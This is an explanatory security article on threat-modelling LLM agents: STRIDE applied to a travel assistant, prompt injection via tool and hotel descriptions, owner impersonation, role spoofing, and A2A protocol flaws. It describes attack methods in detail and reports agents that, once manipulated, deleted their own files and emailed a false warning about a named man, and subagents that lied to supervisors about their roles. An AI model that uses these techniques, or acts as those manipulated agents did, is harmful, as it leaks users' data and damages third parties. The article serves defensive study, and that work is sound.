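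A misplaced trust boundary can hide a threat. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applied STRIDE per element to a healthcare assistant with eight trust boundaries, and assumed that flows inside a boundary were secure. If Alice's company made that assumption and drew one boundary around all its servers, it would never examine the flow that carries her hospital appointment from memory to prompt assembly. Hernan and colleagues were more cautious and favoured examining internal flows too, but with less effort.

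### Step 3: Apply STRIDE

In Hernan and colleagues' chart, external entities are open to spoofing and repudiation. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes are open to all six types of threat. Alice's assistant has 6 external entities, 4 processes, 2 data stores and 20 data flows, which gives 12 + 24 + 6 + 60 = 102 candidate threats.

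Most of them matter little. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counted at least 18 threats for a tiny diagram and found that many were not meaningful. An attacker who blocked the report program, for instance, would delay a weekly email. The team merges duplicates and ranks the rest by impact, using likelihood only to choose the kind of response, since Microsoft objects to multiplying the two. It keeps these ten:

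| No. | Element or flow | What could go wrong | STRIDE type | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hotel agent | The assistant selects a false hotel agent that copies a real one's description | Spoofing | Identity check before any data leaves |
| 2 | Dispatcher | Bob writes that Alice has approved an upgrade, and the assistant charges her card | Elevation of privilege | Approvals only from Alice's own account |
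| 3 | Prompt assembly | A hotel's description contains an order to book the most expensive suite | Tampering | Price limit and Alice's approval |
| 4 | Memory | Someone plants a false rule that certain flights are free | Tampering | Prices only from the booking service |
| 5 | Memory to prompt assembly | A private fact of Alice's appears in a conversation with Bob | Information disclosure | Filter on who may see each note |
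| 6 | Calendar service to dispatcher | Bob asks about Alice's other appointments, and the assistant looks them up | Information disclosure | Calendar access with Bob's permissions only |
| 7 | Dispatcher to hotel agent | The assistant sends more personal details than the search needs | Information disclosure | Request form with fixed fields |
| 8 | Dispatcher to hotel agent | The two agents keep asking each other for confirmation | Denial of service | Limit on messages per booking |
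| 9 | Alice | Alice denies approving a payment, and the log cannot settle it | Repudiation | Signed record of each approval |
| 10 | Dispatcher to payment service | A payment goes through twice, after a replay or an automatic retry | Tampering | One-time identifier for each payment |

The STRIDE types alone would not have produced all of these threats. The hotel's planted instruction and the question about a colleague's calendar come from a booking assistant described in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). The free flights come from OWASP's example of a travel agent whose memory an attacker corrupts by repeating a false pricing rule. The repeated payment is similar to a case from Hernan and colleagues, in which a salesperson submits the same sales twice to win a trip to Hawaii. They had missed it in their discussion and found it only when they went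 through a prepared list of questions.

The format resembles the Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model*, a British model of a fictional grants service. It numbers 14 threats on the diagram and lists controls with the effort each needs, which can be a reason to choose one over another. To stop someone diverting a grant to another bank account, the department could check that account details match the organisation, or it could stop users changing the details themselves and have staff validate each request. The first control would take several months and the second several days.

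A table like this treats each threat separately, and Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, argues that STRIDE misses attacks on agents for this reason. Every component can pass its own check while an attack moves through all of them. For example, a hotel's description could contain instructions for the model to look up Alice's notes and include them in its next message to the hotel agent, and the memory store, the model and the message channel would each be working as designed.

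Schneider recommends checking every type of session for what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and the ability to send information out. Alice's sessions have all three, and the remedy is to remove one. The assistant needs her notes and the hotel's offers, so the team restricts what information can be sent out. The dispatcher will send the hotel agent only a city, dates, a number of guests and a price limit.

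Leaving that choice to the model would be risky. *ConVerse* (2025) tested seven models as personal assistants that dealt with outside service agents, in travel and two other areas. Attempts to extract private information succeeded in up to 88% of cases, and the stronger models leaked more. Newer models may do better, but the protection from a form without a field for medical details doesn't depend on how well the model behaves.

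### Step 4: Follow three threats to a control and a test

#### A false hotel agent

According to Microsoft, a well-written threat states who the attacker is, the conditions the attack needs, what the attacker does and the consequences. Here, a fraudster publishes an agent card that copies a real hotel company's. The attack works if the assistant chooses hotel agents by their published descriptions. The fake agent offers a low price, receives the travellers' dates and asks for a deposit.

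The control is a list of approved hotel companies, each with a cryptographic key. The dispatcher sends nothing until the agent proves it holds the right key. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* recommends verifying identity this way and rejecting any role that an agent merely claims.

The team tests this by publishing a false agent in a copy of the system, with the real agent's name and description but a lower price. The assistant passes if the dispatcher refuses to connect to the false agent, no traveller's details leave the system and the real agent can still connect. If the model merely chooses the real agent in one run, that is weak evidence, because it may choose differently next time.

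As Schneider advises, the team then asks what happens if the control fails. It switches off the identity check and repeats the test. The request for a deposit should now reach Alice as an approval screen that shows an unfamiliar payee. The dispatcher has to build that screen from the payment request itself, since a manipulated model might misdescribe the payment. Even then, Alice's approval is a weak last defence. Microsoft's testers spent a year attacking deployed agents, and the failure they exploited most consistently was human approval being bypassed, partly by wearing people down with requests.

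#### Alice's appointment in Bob's conversation

When Bob asks about flying back on Friday, the assistant searches its memory and finds Alice's note. To be helpful, it could tell Bob that Friday doesn't suit her because she has to go to hospital. That would leak her private information without an attack, so the threat's "attacker" entry stays empty.

Microsoft's guidance on memory calls for deterministic systems outside the model to control access. The team therefore stores each note with a list of the people who were present, and prompt assembly includes a note only if everyone in the current conversation is on its list. The filter has to act before the model runs, because once a note is in the context window, only the model's own behaviour prevents its disclosure.

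In the test, one tester logs in as Alice and tells the assistant an invented fact containing an unusual word. Another logs in as Bob and asks direct and indirect questions about Alice's plans. The team searches both the assembled prompts and the replies for the word, because a model with the fact in its prompt may omit it in ten runs and mention it in the eleventh. Alice should still be able to retrieve the fact when she is alone.

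The calendar must be connected during this test, since the appointment is probably there too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* suggests giving the agent the same calendar access as the user it acts for, and letting it see free time slots without event descriptions. Withholding the descriptions also keeps out instructions that a stranger has hidden in an invitation.

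The filter makes the assistant less useful, because it could now book Alice on a Friday flight at Bob's request. One solution is for the assistant to ask Alice whether it may tell Bob that she has to be back on Thursday, without telling him why.

#### Two agents that keep asking for confirmation

The assistant asks the hotel agent to confirm a price. The hotel agent replies that it will do so once the assistant confirms the dates. The assistant confirms them and asks again about the price, which may have changed, and the hotel agent asks again about the dates. Each message is reasonable, and each requires a model call on both sides.

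The control is a counter in the dispatcher that allows, say, eight messages to the hotel agent per booking, then stops the exchange and notifies Alice. To test this, the team replaces the hotel agent with a small program that answers every message with a new request for confirmation, worded differently each time so that a check for repeated text would miss it. The assistant passes if it sends exactly eight messages, makes no payment and notifies Alice. The count must also carry over to a new session, or the assistant could start again at zero. A second test with an ordinary booking that needs five or six messages shows whether the limit is too low.

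Published test collections can supply further attacks. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), for example, includes travel agents that handle bookings, payments and messages to hosts, and covers both outside attackers and malicious users. Neither causes the accidental loop, so a team will probably have to write that test itself.

### Step 5: State the remaining risk

Microsoft regards some remaining risk as a normal property of AI systems and asks for a response plan for every threat, including unlikely ones. After the tests, the team's record could read as follows:

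- **False hotel agent:** An intruder who takes over a real hotel company's agent will pass the identity check. The fixed form limits what the intruder learns, and the company can remove the hotel from its list.
- **Private facts:** Bob may guess something from Alice's early flight, and a note may carry the wrong list of people. Alice can view and delete her notes, and the log records every change to memory.
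- **Confirmation loop:** A faulty exchange still wastes up to eight messages, and a complicated booking may need a person to finish it.
- **Planted text:** A hotel's description can still influence which hotel the assistant recommends. Alice may end up in a worse hotel, at a price she approved.

*Design Patterns* describes a partial defence against planted text. The agent commits to a plan before it reads anything from outside, and a separate model without tools rates the hotels. A flattering description could still raise a hotel's rating, but it could not make the agent do something that wasn't in the plan. The company might reasonably accept the remaining risk.

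The team may also have overlooked some threats. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) cites an earlier study of STRIDE which found that analysts tend to miss threats and take a relatively long time. It also cites evidence that written descriptions of a system are sometimes more useful than the diagram for checking coverage, so the story of Alice's appointment is worth keeping in the file with the table.

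### Adding a visa checker

Some weeks later, the company adds another tool, a visa checker from a third company. The assistant sends it a question in plain text, and it returns a list of the documents a traveller needs.

The diagram gains an external entity and three flows: the question, the answer and the tool's description. Prompt assembly now includes that description in everything the model reads. (The company wrote the descriptions of the calendar and payment tools itself.) The entity adds 2 candidate threats and the flows add 9, bringing the total to 113.

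The new tool also affects the risk to parts of the system that nobody has changed. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes an attack pattern in which a finance team gives its agent a third-party tool for checking bank details, without a separate security review. Someone later edits the tool's description to add a hidden instruction to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to each request. The agent follows the instruction, and there may be no alert because the tool is approved and the agent is allowed to read invoices. Microsoft places the weakness in the trust boundary between the systems.

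A changed description of the visa checker could likewise contain an instruction to include everything the assistant knows about the traveller in its question. If Alice then asked about visas, details of her hospital appointment would be sent outside the company. The memory filter and the hotel agent's fixed form would both still pass their tests, but neither would prevent the leak, because Alice is allowed to see her own note and the question does not go through the hotel agent.

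This is why the team has to redraw the diagram and repeat the analysis. *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* describes the threats to an element as permanent only while the diagram is accurate and the design stays the same. The new diagram shows that the way out the team had narrowed is open again. The team can replace the free-text question with fields for nationality, destination and dates. It can also follow Microsoft's advice to treat tool descriptions as system prompts, so that a changed description has no effect until someone reviews it. The new test is to change the description on a test server and check that the assistant still uses the approved version.

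An internal tool can change the analysis just as much. Bishop Fox modelled three versions of its flight-booking agent. The simplest only looked things up in an internal database, and it faced almost the same threats as an ordinary program would. The last could write to the approvals database, so someone who manipulated it could make it approve its own bookings. If Alice's company gave her assistant that kind of access, her approval would no longer protect the card.

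## Impersonation through names and messages

In the threat model of Alice's travel assistant, Bob could have an upgrade charged to her card by sending a message saying that she had approved it, without stealing a password. A display name, a job title or a note headed "from the supervisor" can mislead an agent in the same way, because the agent infers who is speaking from text that anyone who can reach it can write.

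### From a display name to a privileged action

When people reach an agent through a chat service, a request passes through roughly these steps:

1. The sender chooses a display name. On the chat service Discord, people can change theirs, although the user ID behind it stays the same.
2. The chat service delivers the message to the harness with details of the account.
3. The harness checks whether this account may contact the agent at all.
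4. The harness adds the message to the context window, perhaps without the user ID.
5. The model infers who is speaking from the name, the tone and the content.
6. The model requests a tool call, such as deleting a file, and the harness runs it with the agent's own permissions.

A proper check would match the user ID against a list of known people before step 6 and look up what that person may do. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a check in the April 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat channels, memory and tools, and of three related programs. None of the four gave the model a stable identifier for the sender. SecLawAI passed on the sender's first name from Telegram, a chat service where senders can edit their names. IronClaw kept a user ID internally but dropped it when preparing messages for the model. OpenClaw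 and NemoClaw, which is built around it, checked only whether the sender was the owner, and used the result only to block tools reserved for owners. For other tools, the model had to judge who was asking.

OpenClaw's developers chose this design on purpose, since their security policy covers only "a personal assistant (one trusted operator)". That is reasonable when only the owner can message the agent, but much less so on a chat server where many other people can message it too.

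### A false owner in a new channel

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, put six OpenClaw agents on that kind of server. Four (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual machine, a Discord connection, an email account, memory that lasted between sessions, and unrestricted access to the shell, the command line that controls the machine. Files describing the agent's character, instructions and user went into its context window at every turn, and the agent could rewrite them. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them.

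In the study's eighth case, a researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, and this time Ash accepted it. On the researcher's instructions, Ash began preparing to shut down the system, deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access. In STRIDE's terms, spoofing led directly to elevation of privilege.

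Ash's defence did not carry over to the new channel because it relied only on text in the first channel's context window. There, Ash could compare the new "Chris" with earlier messages from the same user ID and refer to its own refusals. The new channel started a session without that history. Ash apparently had no permanent record of the real Chris's user ID, so it relied on the name and the tone of the conversation.

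Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's standing instructions, which would work across Discord channels. Emails carry no Discord ID, so every other way of reaching the agent would need its own identifier. The harness must also include the sender's ID in the prompt. Ash evidently received Discord IDs in at least one channel, but Siu and colleagues found that OpenClaw's April code passed on only the message text. The version or the chat connection may explain the difference. A team that relies on this defence should check that the assembled prompt contains the ID.

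After the two weeks, another researcher used the same trick to make Ash email its contacts an invented warning that a named man was a danger to others. Within minutes, several participants asked about it. Someone who impersonates an agent's owner can therefore harm people who have never dealt with the agent.

Shapira and colleagues showed that this failure can happen in a realistic deployment, but they did not set out to estimate how often such attempts succeed. Several researchers had tried to pose as an owner and failed before one found a method that worked.

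### Text that imitates the user

A false owner sends their own message, whereas role spoofing hides the false speaker's words inside something the agent reads, such as a web page. The model then mistakes part of a tool return for the user's words. In principle, the model could always tell the difference, because the harness starts each message with a special token that ordinary text cannot produce, followed directly by the speaker's role.

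Crude forgeries often fail. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher tried more than 14 variations on fake administrator tags, and the agent dismissed them all as text without authority. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had much more success by copying both the style of a user's message and the layout around it. They gave models malicious tasks from AgentDojo, a collection of prompt injection tests, once as a genuine user request and once planted in a tool return. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the genuine requests and 47.8% of the planted ones. Claude Opus 5 followed the planted ones slightly more often, at 29.7% against 28.6%. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also followed both at similar rates, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed planted tasks about two-thirds as often as genuine ones.

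In these tests, the attacker could put any characters into the tool return. A well-built product would filter some of them out, so its rates may be lower.

The models seem to infer who is speaking from the text's style and layout, because in ordinary training data those cues almost always match the speaker's true role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that style had more influence than the role tag on how models internally represented the speaker. Training a model to resist one forged cue may leave it vulnerable to the other. Edelman and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist imitations of style, but forged layout still fooled it.

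### Messages between agents

A message from another agent also reaches the model as text. A line attributing an order to the supervisor proves nothing unless the harness itself has verified the sender and attached the sender's identity to the message.

Even a verified sender can lie about its role. *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2026) simulated a system in which a supervisor assigns tasks to nine specialised subagents. One subagent tells the supervisor that its role has grown and that it should be involved in tasks outside its area. In some versions, it supports this claim with forged records of earlier work. The table shows how often the supervisor then involved it in such tasks. Within each system, all the agents ran on the same model.

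| Model | Bare claim | Claim with forged records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 83% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% | 68% |
| Kimi-K3 | 52% | 69% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 16% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 16% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1% | 53% |

Gemini-3.6-Flash would have looked fairly safe in a test that used only bare claims. Users would probably not have noticed the attack, since the systems still completed at least 96% of tasks after a bare claim. Instructing the supervisor not to accept other agents' claims of authority reduced GPT-5.6-Sol's rate for bare claims from 83% to 26%, but did little against a subagent that pretended later requests belonged to its unfinished task.

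False claims can also persist after the attack ends. In one run with Qwen3.8-Flash, the attacker stopped at task 63, but the claims had entered the system's memory, and the share of tasks involving the subagent rose to about 67% near task 80. Ash's justified suspicion, by contrast, was lost when its session ended.

The label on a subagent can also affect whether a supervisor obtains its answer. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave supervisors four subagents, one of which had a risky goal, and labelled each as coming from the supervisor's own model family or a different one. They tested two models from each of the GPT-5.6, Kimi, GLM and Minimax families. The supervisors obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. That answer determined what the system did in 18.1% of tasks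 with true labels and 25.3% with reversed labels. Some of the difference may have another cause, because the examples in the paper change the group of subagents along with the label.

Both studies test whether a supervisor believes its subagents. It may be easier to fool a subagent by impersonating its supervisor, since the subagent's job is to follow the supervisor's orders.

### Checking the account outside the model

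There is less research on defences than on attacks. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) surveyed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and counted 3.9 on attacks for each one on defence.

The strongest defence is to tie authority to an authenticated account and have ordinary code check it before each tool call. Ash's harness would then have blocked the shutdown whatever the display name was. Siu and colleagues estimated the effect with 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but they differ in one fact supplied by the harness, so the agent should act in one and refuse in the other. A model passes a pair only if it gets both right. Without that fact, ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 5.8% of pairs on average, no more than chance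 variation between runs would produce. With full information about senders and permissions, they passed 49.3%, and adding a perfect outside check raised this to 62.9%.

The outside check stopped every unauthorised action, so the remaining failures were all legitimate requests that the models did not complete. Sometimes they refused only because a file contained personnel data. A harness can't fix these failures because it can't make the model request a call.

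An account check also fails if somebody else controls the account. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) lists stolen tokens and badly configured logins among the ways this happens. Planted text is a separate problem, because a tool call prompted by a malicious document in Alice's own session carries her authority. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) therefore proposes requiring every action to trace back to an authenticated user's instruction. To enforce this, the harness would have to track what text caused each call, which a list of accounts and permissions cannot do.

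### Sender labels from the harness

Until harnesses can track causes in this way, they can at least label each text with its source. Siu and colleagues had the harness place two lines above every tool return, one naming the author and the other showing whether the harness had verified that author. On the pairs where only the document's author changed, the average pass rate rose from 6.2% to 49.6%. The models correctly held back in 91.2% of cases with an unverified author, but they carried out only 58.0% of the requests from verified colleagues.

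An attacker can write similar lines inside a document. Ten models were instructed to ignore such lines. Six always did, but the forgeries worked in 25 of the 300 runs across all ten. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants of permission. Removing lookalike lines from documents before the model reads them would be a sensible extra defence.

Even a genuine label may have little influence. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions from different sources and varied how each instruction arrived. When an operator's policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model they tested usually followed the later instructions, although the system role is supposed to outrank the others. At most 2.92% of the replies that followed one side mentioned the conflict or hedged, so a person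 reading the output would rarely know about the conflict.

A supervisor can also place too much trust in a subagent whose identity is genuine, since a verified name confirms who gave the advice but not whether the advice is safe. When Mao and colleagues had the system prove to the supervisor, Minimax-M3, that the subagents' displayed identities were genuine, harmful outcomes increased in all three harnesses they tried. Hiding the identities improved 20 of 24 measurements, though harmful outcomes still rose slightly in two harnesses.

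Edelman and colleagues trained a simple detector to read from the model's internal activity which role the model assigns to each piece of text. The harness identifies the true sender of each piece, so the detector can raise an alarm when the model treats part of a tool return as the user's words. It separated clean conversations from spoofed ones almost perfectly, but only someone with access to the model's internals can run it.

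### Confirmation and behavioural profiling

An agent can also ask the supposed sender to confirm a request through a second channel, but this works only if the attacker doesn't control that channel. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and warned that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents rightly distrusted the email, but they then asked Andy's Discord account whether it was genuine and accepted its answer. An impostor controlling that account would have given the same answer. The two agents also treated each other's agreement as further evidence, although both had relied on the same account.

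They also rejected every other proof of identity the researcher offered. That was prudent here, but it would have shut out a real owner who had lost access. The owner and the agent's operator need to agree on the second channel and a recovery procedure in advance.

The harness should decide when to ask for confirmation. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested a checklist in the agent's instructions that tells the agent to verify the owner's intent unless it can trace an action to a clear instruction from the owner. The checklist would probably not have helped Ash, which had received a clear instruction from someone it mistook for the owner.

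Behavioural profiling compares a sender's current behaviour with its past behaviour and flags differences. Extra tool calls are a possible signal. Zhang and colleagues found that successful attacks added 4.43 calls per task on average, compared with 0.58 for failed ones. They measured the increase against a clean run of the same task, which a live system usually doesn't have, and they did not test how reliably it would detect an attack.

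A patient impostor can also shape the profile. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes malicious agents that build trust over many rounds before exploiting it. By then, the profile would include the impostor's good behaviour. Writing style is a particularly weak basis for a profile, because an attacker who has read a few of the owner's messages can copy it.

Profiling is probably most useful as a warning signal alongside an account check. Ash had in effect built a small profile of the researcher in the first channel. If the harness had stored that profile under the user ID, it would still have been available when "Chris" opened the second channel.

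## Proving identity between agents and along delegation chains

Checking a sender's account outside the model works only if the harness already has a record of the account. Alice's employer can keep a list of its own staff, but the hotel agent belongs to another company and may pass work to agents that neither Alice nor her employer has heard of. A2A, the protocol that connects these agents, has its own ways of identifying them.

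### Who identifies whom at each stage

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) divides an A2A exchange into six stages. The table applies these stages to an example in which Alice's assistant (the client) asks a hotel agent (the remote agent) for a room. The identification rules come from version 1.0.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

| Stage | What happens | What identifies the parties |
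|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The assistant fetches the hotel agent's card | The website's security certificate, plus a signature on the card if the publisher added one |
| Authentication | The assistant obtains the kind of credential that the card asks for, such as an access token or an API key | The certificate identifies the hotel agent, and the credential identifies the assistant |
| Initiation | The assistant sends a message, and the hotel agent replies or opens a task | The same credential; a new task also gets an identifier |
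| Execution | The hotel agent works on the task and reports progress | The same credential when the assistant asks for news; a token chosen by the assistant can identify updates that the hotel agent sends unprompted |
| Interruption | The hotel agent pauses to ask for information or authorisation | The same credentials, which cover only these two agents |
| Termination | The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected | The connection and the task identifier |

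The client sends its credential in the header of each web request, outside the text that the model reads, so a stranger can't fake it by changing a display name or writing "from Alice's assistant" in a message. But the credential identifies only the program at the other end of the connection. The hotel agent can verify that a request came from the assistant, but the message has no standard field to identify Alice.

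A2A also labels each message "user" or "agent", and it labels everything the client sends "user", even if a program wrote it. The hotel agent's harness should therefore add the authenticated caller's name itself.

### What a signature on an agent card proves

Before it delegates anything, the assistant may want to know four things about the hotel agent:

- Who published its description?
- Does it have the skills it claims?
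- On whose behalf is it acting?
- Is it behaving as intended?

A signature settles only who published the description, and only if the assistant has a reliable copy of the publisher's key.

To sign a card, the publisher puts its contents into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, and uses a private key to compute a signature from the result. The client rebuilds the same form from the card it received and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered the card, the check fails. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which a card copies a trusted one and changes only the web address where clients send their work. A client that already has the real company's key would catch this.

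The card can also include a web address for fetching the key, so a fraudster can sign a false card with their own key and link to it. The signature then passes the check, although it proves only that nobody has altered the fraudster's card. The specification lets clients use a store of trusted keys instead but does not require it, so the team in the worked example kept its own list of approved hotel companies and their keys. Ghumare similarly recommends verifying the signature first, then deciding whether you would give work to the organisation behind the key.

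Signing is also optional. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which cites the specification as it stood on 2 November 2026, describes the resulting assurance as "a baseline rather than a guarantee". It adds that A2A cannot attach legal obligations to the organisation behind an agent, so a valid signature does not establish who must compensate Alice for a bad booking.

Few agents publish cards at the standard public address so far. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people read all of them and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. The malicious card was for an agent called Einstein, and its publisher used the description to tell other agents that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tools. A signature would not have prevented this, because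 the text came from the card's own publisher.

### A2ABreak and the attacker who obeys every rule

A2ABreak, which Lotfi and colleagues released in September 2026, searches for attacks that remain possible when all parties obey every "must" and "should" in the A2A specification and switch on every optional safeguard, including card signing. The adversary has logged in properly and sends only valid messages, acting as a client, a remote agent or an intermediary between two other parties. The analysis leaves out programming errors and broken encryption.

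Lotfi and colleagues count a flaw only if the specification states a security goal but has no rule that prevents a series of valid steps from violating it. Such a flaw affects every product that follows the specification, unless the product's developers add their own protection. Products that skip the optional safeguards will have further weaknesses that A2ABreak did not look for.

The method uses Claude models for most of the work, with people checking the results between stages:

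1. **Turn the specification into statements.** One pass extracts definitions, such as the states a task can be in. A separate pass extracts rules, meaning sentences that contain words such as "must", "should" or "may". The software merges the results and checks each statement against the original text, which leaves 929 statements.
2. **Build a state machine.** This is a map of every state an exchange can be in and every event that moves it to another. Only 283 of the statements describe states or movements. The software builds a map for each of the six stages, joins them and removes duplicates. The final map has 37 states and 76 transitions.
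3. **Look for attacks on the map.** A sensitive step that no permission check guards is one warning sign. For each candidate, the software retraces the attack through the map, looks for any rule that forbids it and searches the specification for the supposedly missing safeguard. Three of the researchers then review what is left.

Five searches produced 17 candidates, of which an automated check rejected one. The researchers confirmed 11 of the other 16, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules prevented the attack. Excluding the duplicate, the precision was 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. Anyone who used the software without human reviewers should expect about one false alarm in every four reports. Reviewing a finding took no more than about 15 minutes.

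Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws that a method finds. With a precision of 73.3%, that score requires a recall of 100%. Nobody has a complete list of A2A's flaws to measure recall against, so the score doesn't measure how many A2ABreak missed.

For comparison, Lotfi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the state machine. It proposed nine attacks over two runs, and none survived the same checks, mostly because the specification already prohibited a step that the attack needed. This is good evidence that the state machine helped, but weaker evidence for their conclusion that one is essential, because the comparison had two runs while A2ABreak had five, and newer models may keep track of a long specification better.

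These are the eleven confirmed flaws:

| Stage | Flaw | STRIDE type |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Nobody verifies the skills an agent claims | Spoofing |
| Discovery | Clients have no fixed basis for trusting the key that signed a card | Spoofing |
| Initiation | One client can enter another client's conversation context | Information disclosure, tampering |
| Execution | A stream of updates can continue after the client loses its access rights | Information disclosure |
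| Execution | Results sent in pieces lack an integrity check | Tampering |
| Execution | Circumstances can change between a check and the action that relies on it | Tampering, elevation of privilege |
| Execution | The remote agent sends updates to a web address that nobody has verified | Denial of service, information disclosure |
| Interruption | An authorisation can grow beyond its intended scope | Elevation of privilege |
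| Interruption | The user's identity disappears over several hops | Spoofing, information disclosure |
| Interruption | Agents can delegate in a circle and block one another | Denial of service |
| Interruption | A paused task has no time limit | Denial of service |

Repudiation is the only STRIDE type missing from the table. It arguably belongs beside the loss of identity, since a company may struggle to prove who requested a payment if the user's name was lost two agents earlier in the chain.

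Lotfi and colleagues built separate machine-checked models of three flaws: unverified skills, shared contexts and the loss of identity. In each model, the attack succeeded against A2A's existing protections and failed once they added their proposed repair. They have not yet reproduced the findings on running agents, so it is unclear how many real products are open to these attacks.

### Skills that nobody has checked

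An agent card lists each skill as a name, a description, some tags and perhaps a few examples, all written by the publisher. The specification doesn't define what these words mean, so, as Ghumare notes, developers have to match tasks to agents with a model call or their own routing table.

A dishonest company could publish an agent that claims to check visa rules. Alice's assistant reads the agent's card, finds that the skill fits, logs in and sends her passport details. The other agent keeps the details and returns an invented list of documents. Every message is valid, so A2A reports no error. If the assistant passes the list to a third agent that fills in application forms, the false information spreads to that agent too.

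Lotfi and colleagues propose that independent organisations attest to skills by signing statements, each tying one skill to one agent and its key for a limited period. The client would get the attester's key from its own settings, never from the card, and would refuse to delegate a sensitive task without a valid attestation.

This replaces trust in thousands of publishers with trust in a few attesters, which is an improvement if the attesters test agents properly and have something to lose when they are wrong. But an agent can change the day after its test if its developer installs a new model or rewrites its instructions. Lotfi and colleagues accept that attestation does not cover how the agent behaves at run time. Shorter validity periods would reduce this problem but require more testing.

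A client can also screen a card's text before its main model reads it. SecCard, a tool by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, combines fixed rules with a second model that has no tools or memory, so an instruction that fools the second model can do little harm. They tested nine models in this role on the 310 real cards. GPT-5.5 caught 89.3% of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the benign ones. Because most cards are benign, about a third of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged 45.7% of the benign cards, too many for automatic screening.

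In a test with attacks planted in copies of 60 benign cards, the best model detected 97.0% of the attacks. But the screening model receives only the card, so it can flag a weather agent that offers to transfer cryptocurrency but cannot detect that a plausible visa checker has no information about visas.

### How a chain loses the user

Lotfi and colleagues describe a chain from a user to agent A, then to agent B, then to agent C. Suppose the user is Alice, A is her assistant and B is a hotel agent with a dishonest owner. C handles loyalty points and needs access to Alice's loyalty account.

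1. Alice logs in to A and asks for a room. At this point, A knows who she is.
2. A passes the task to B and authenticates with its own credentials. B can verify that the request came from A, but it receives no proof of Alice's identity.
3. B passes part of the task to C in the same way. C can verify only B.
4. C needs permission to use the loyalty account, so it sets its task to "authorisation required" and waits.
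5. B sets its own task to the same state, and so does A. The specification allows this so that the request can travel back up the chain.
6. Alice sees a request that appears to come from her own assistant. A2A gives her no way to verify which agent wants the access, or how many agents lie in between.
7. Alice obtains the credential from the loyalty company, which cannot see the chain either. If the credential travels back through B, then B can copy it and use it later for something else.

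The specification includes measures against the theft in step 7. By default, it requires agents to arrange to receive credentials outside the A2A messages, and it warns that credentials sent through a chain are exposed to every agent along the way. It recommends binding a credential to the agent that asked for it. But the request that reaches Alice doesn't reliably identify that agent, so nobody can be sure where to deliver the credential or which agent to bind it to. B could present itself as the agent that needs access.

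Whether this is a flaw in A2A depends on what a protocol ought to cover. The specification treats agents as ordinary business applications and leaves authorisation decisions to each server. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), published by a project that develops identity tools for agents, considers this boundary deliberate because the specification explicitly leaves undefined what a permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. Lotfi and colleagues reply that a protocol that allows chains of authorisation requests also needs a standard way to identify who started them. Their case is stronger when the agents belong to different companies. Alice's employer can attach her name to messages between its own agents, but C can interpret and trust that name only if all the companies in the chain use the same format.

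Eon, a cloud data company, moved three specialist agents in its internal assistant behind the A2A protocol. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the team found that A2A does not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for a second person to check the answer. The team would still choose A2A.

### Tokens that keep the original user

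Lotfi and colleagues suggest repairing the delegation chain with three additions based on OAuth, a family of standards that lets a program act for a user without the user's password. The additions involve tokens, digital passes that a server checks before allowing an action.

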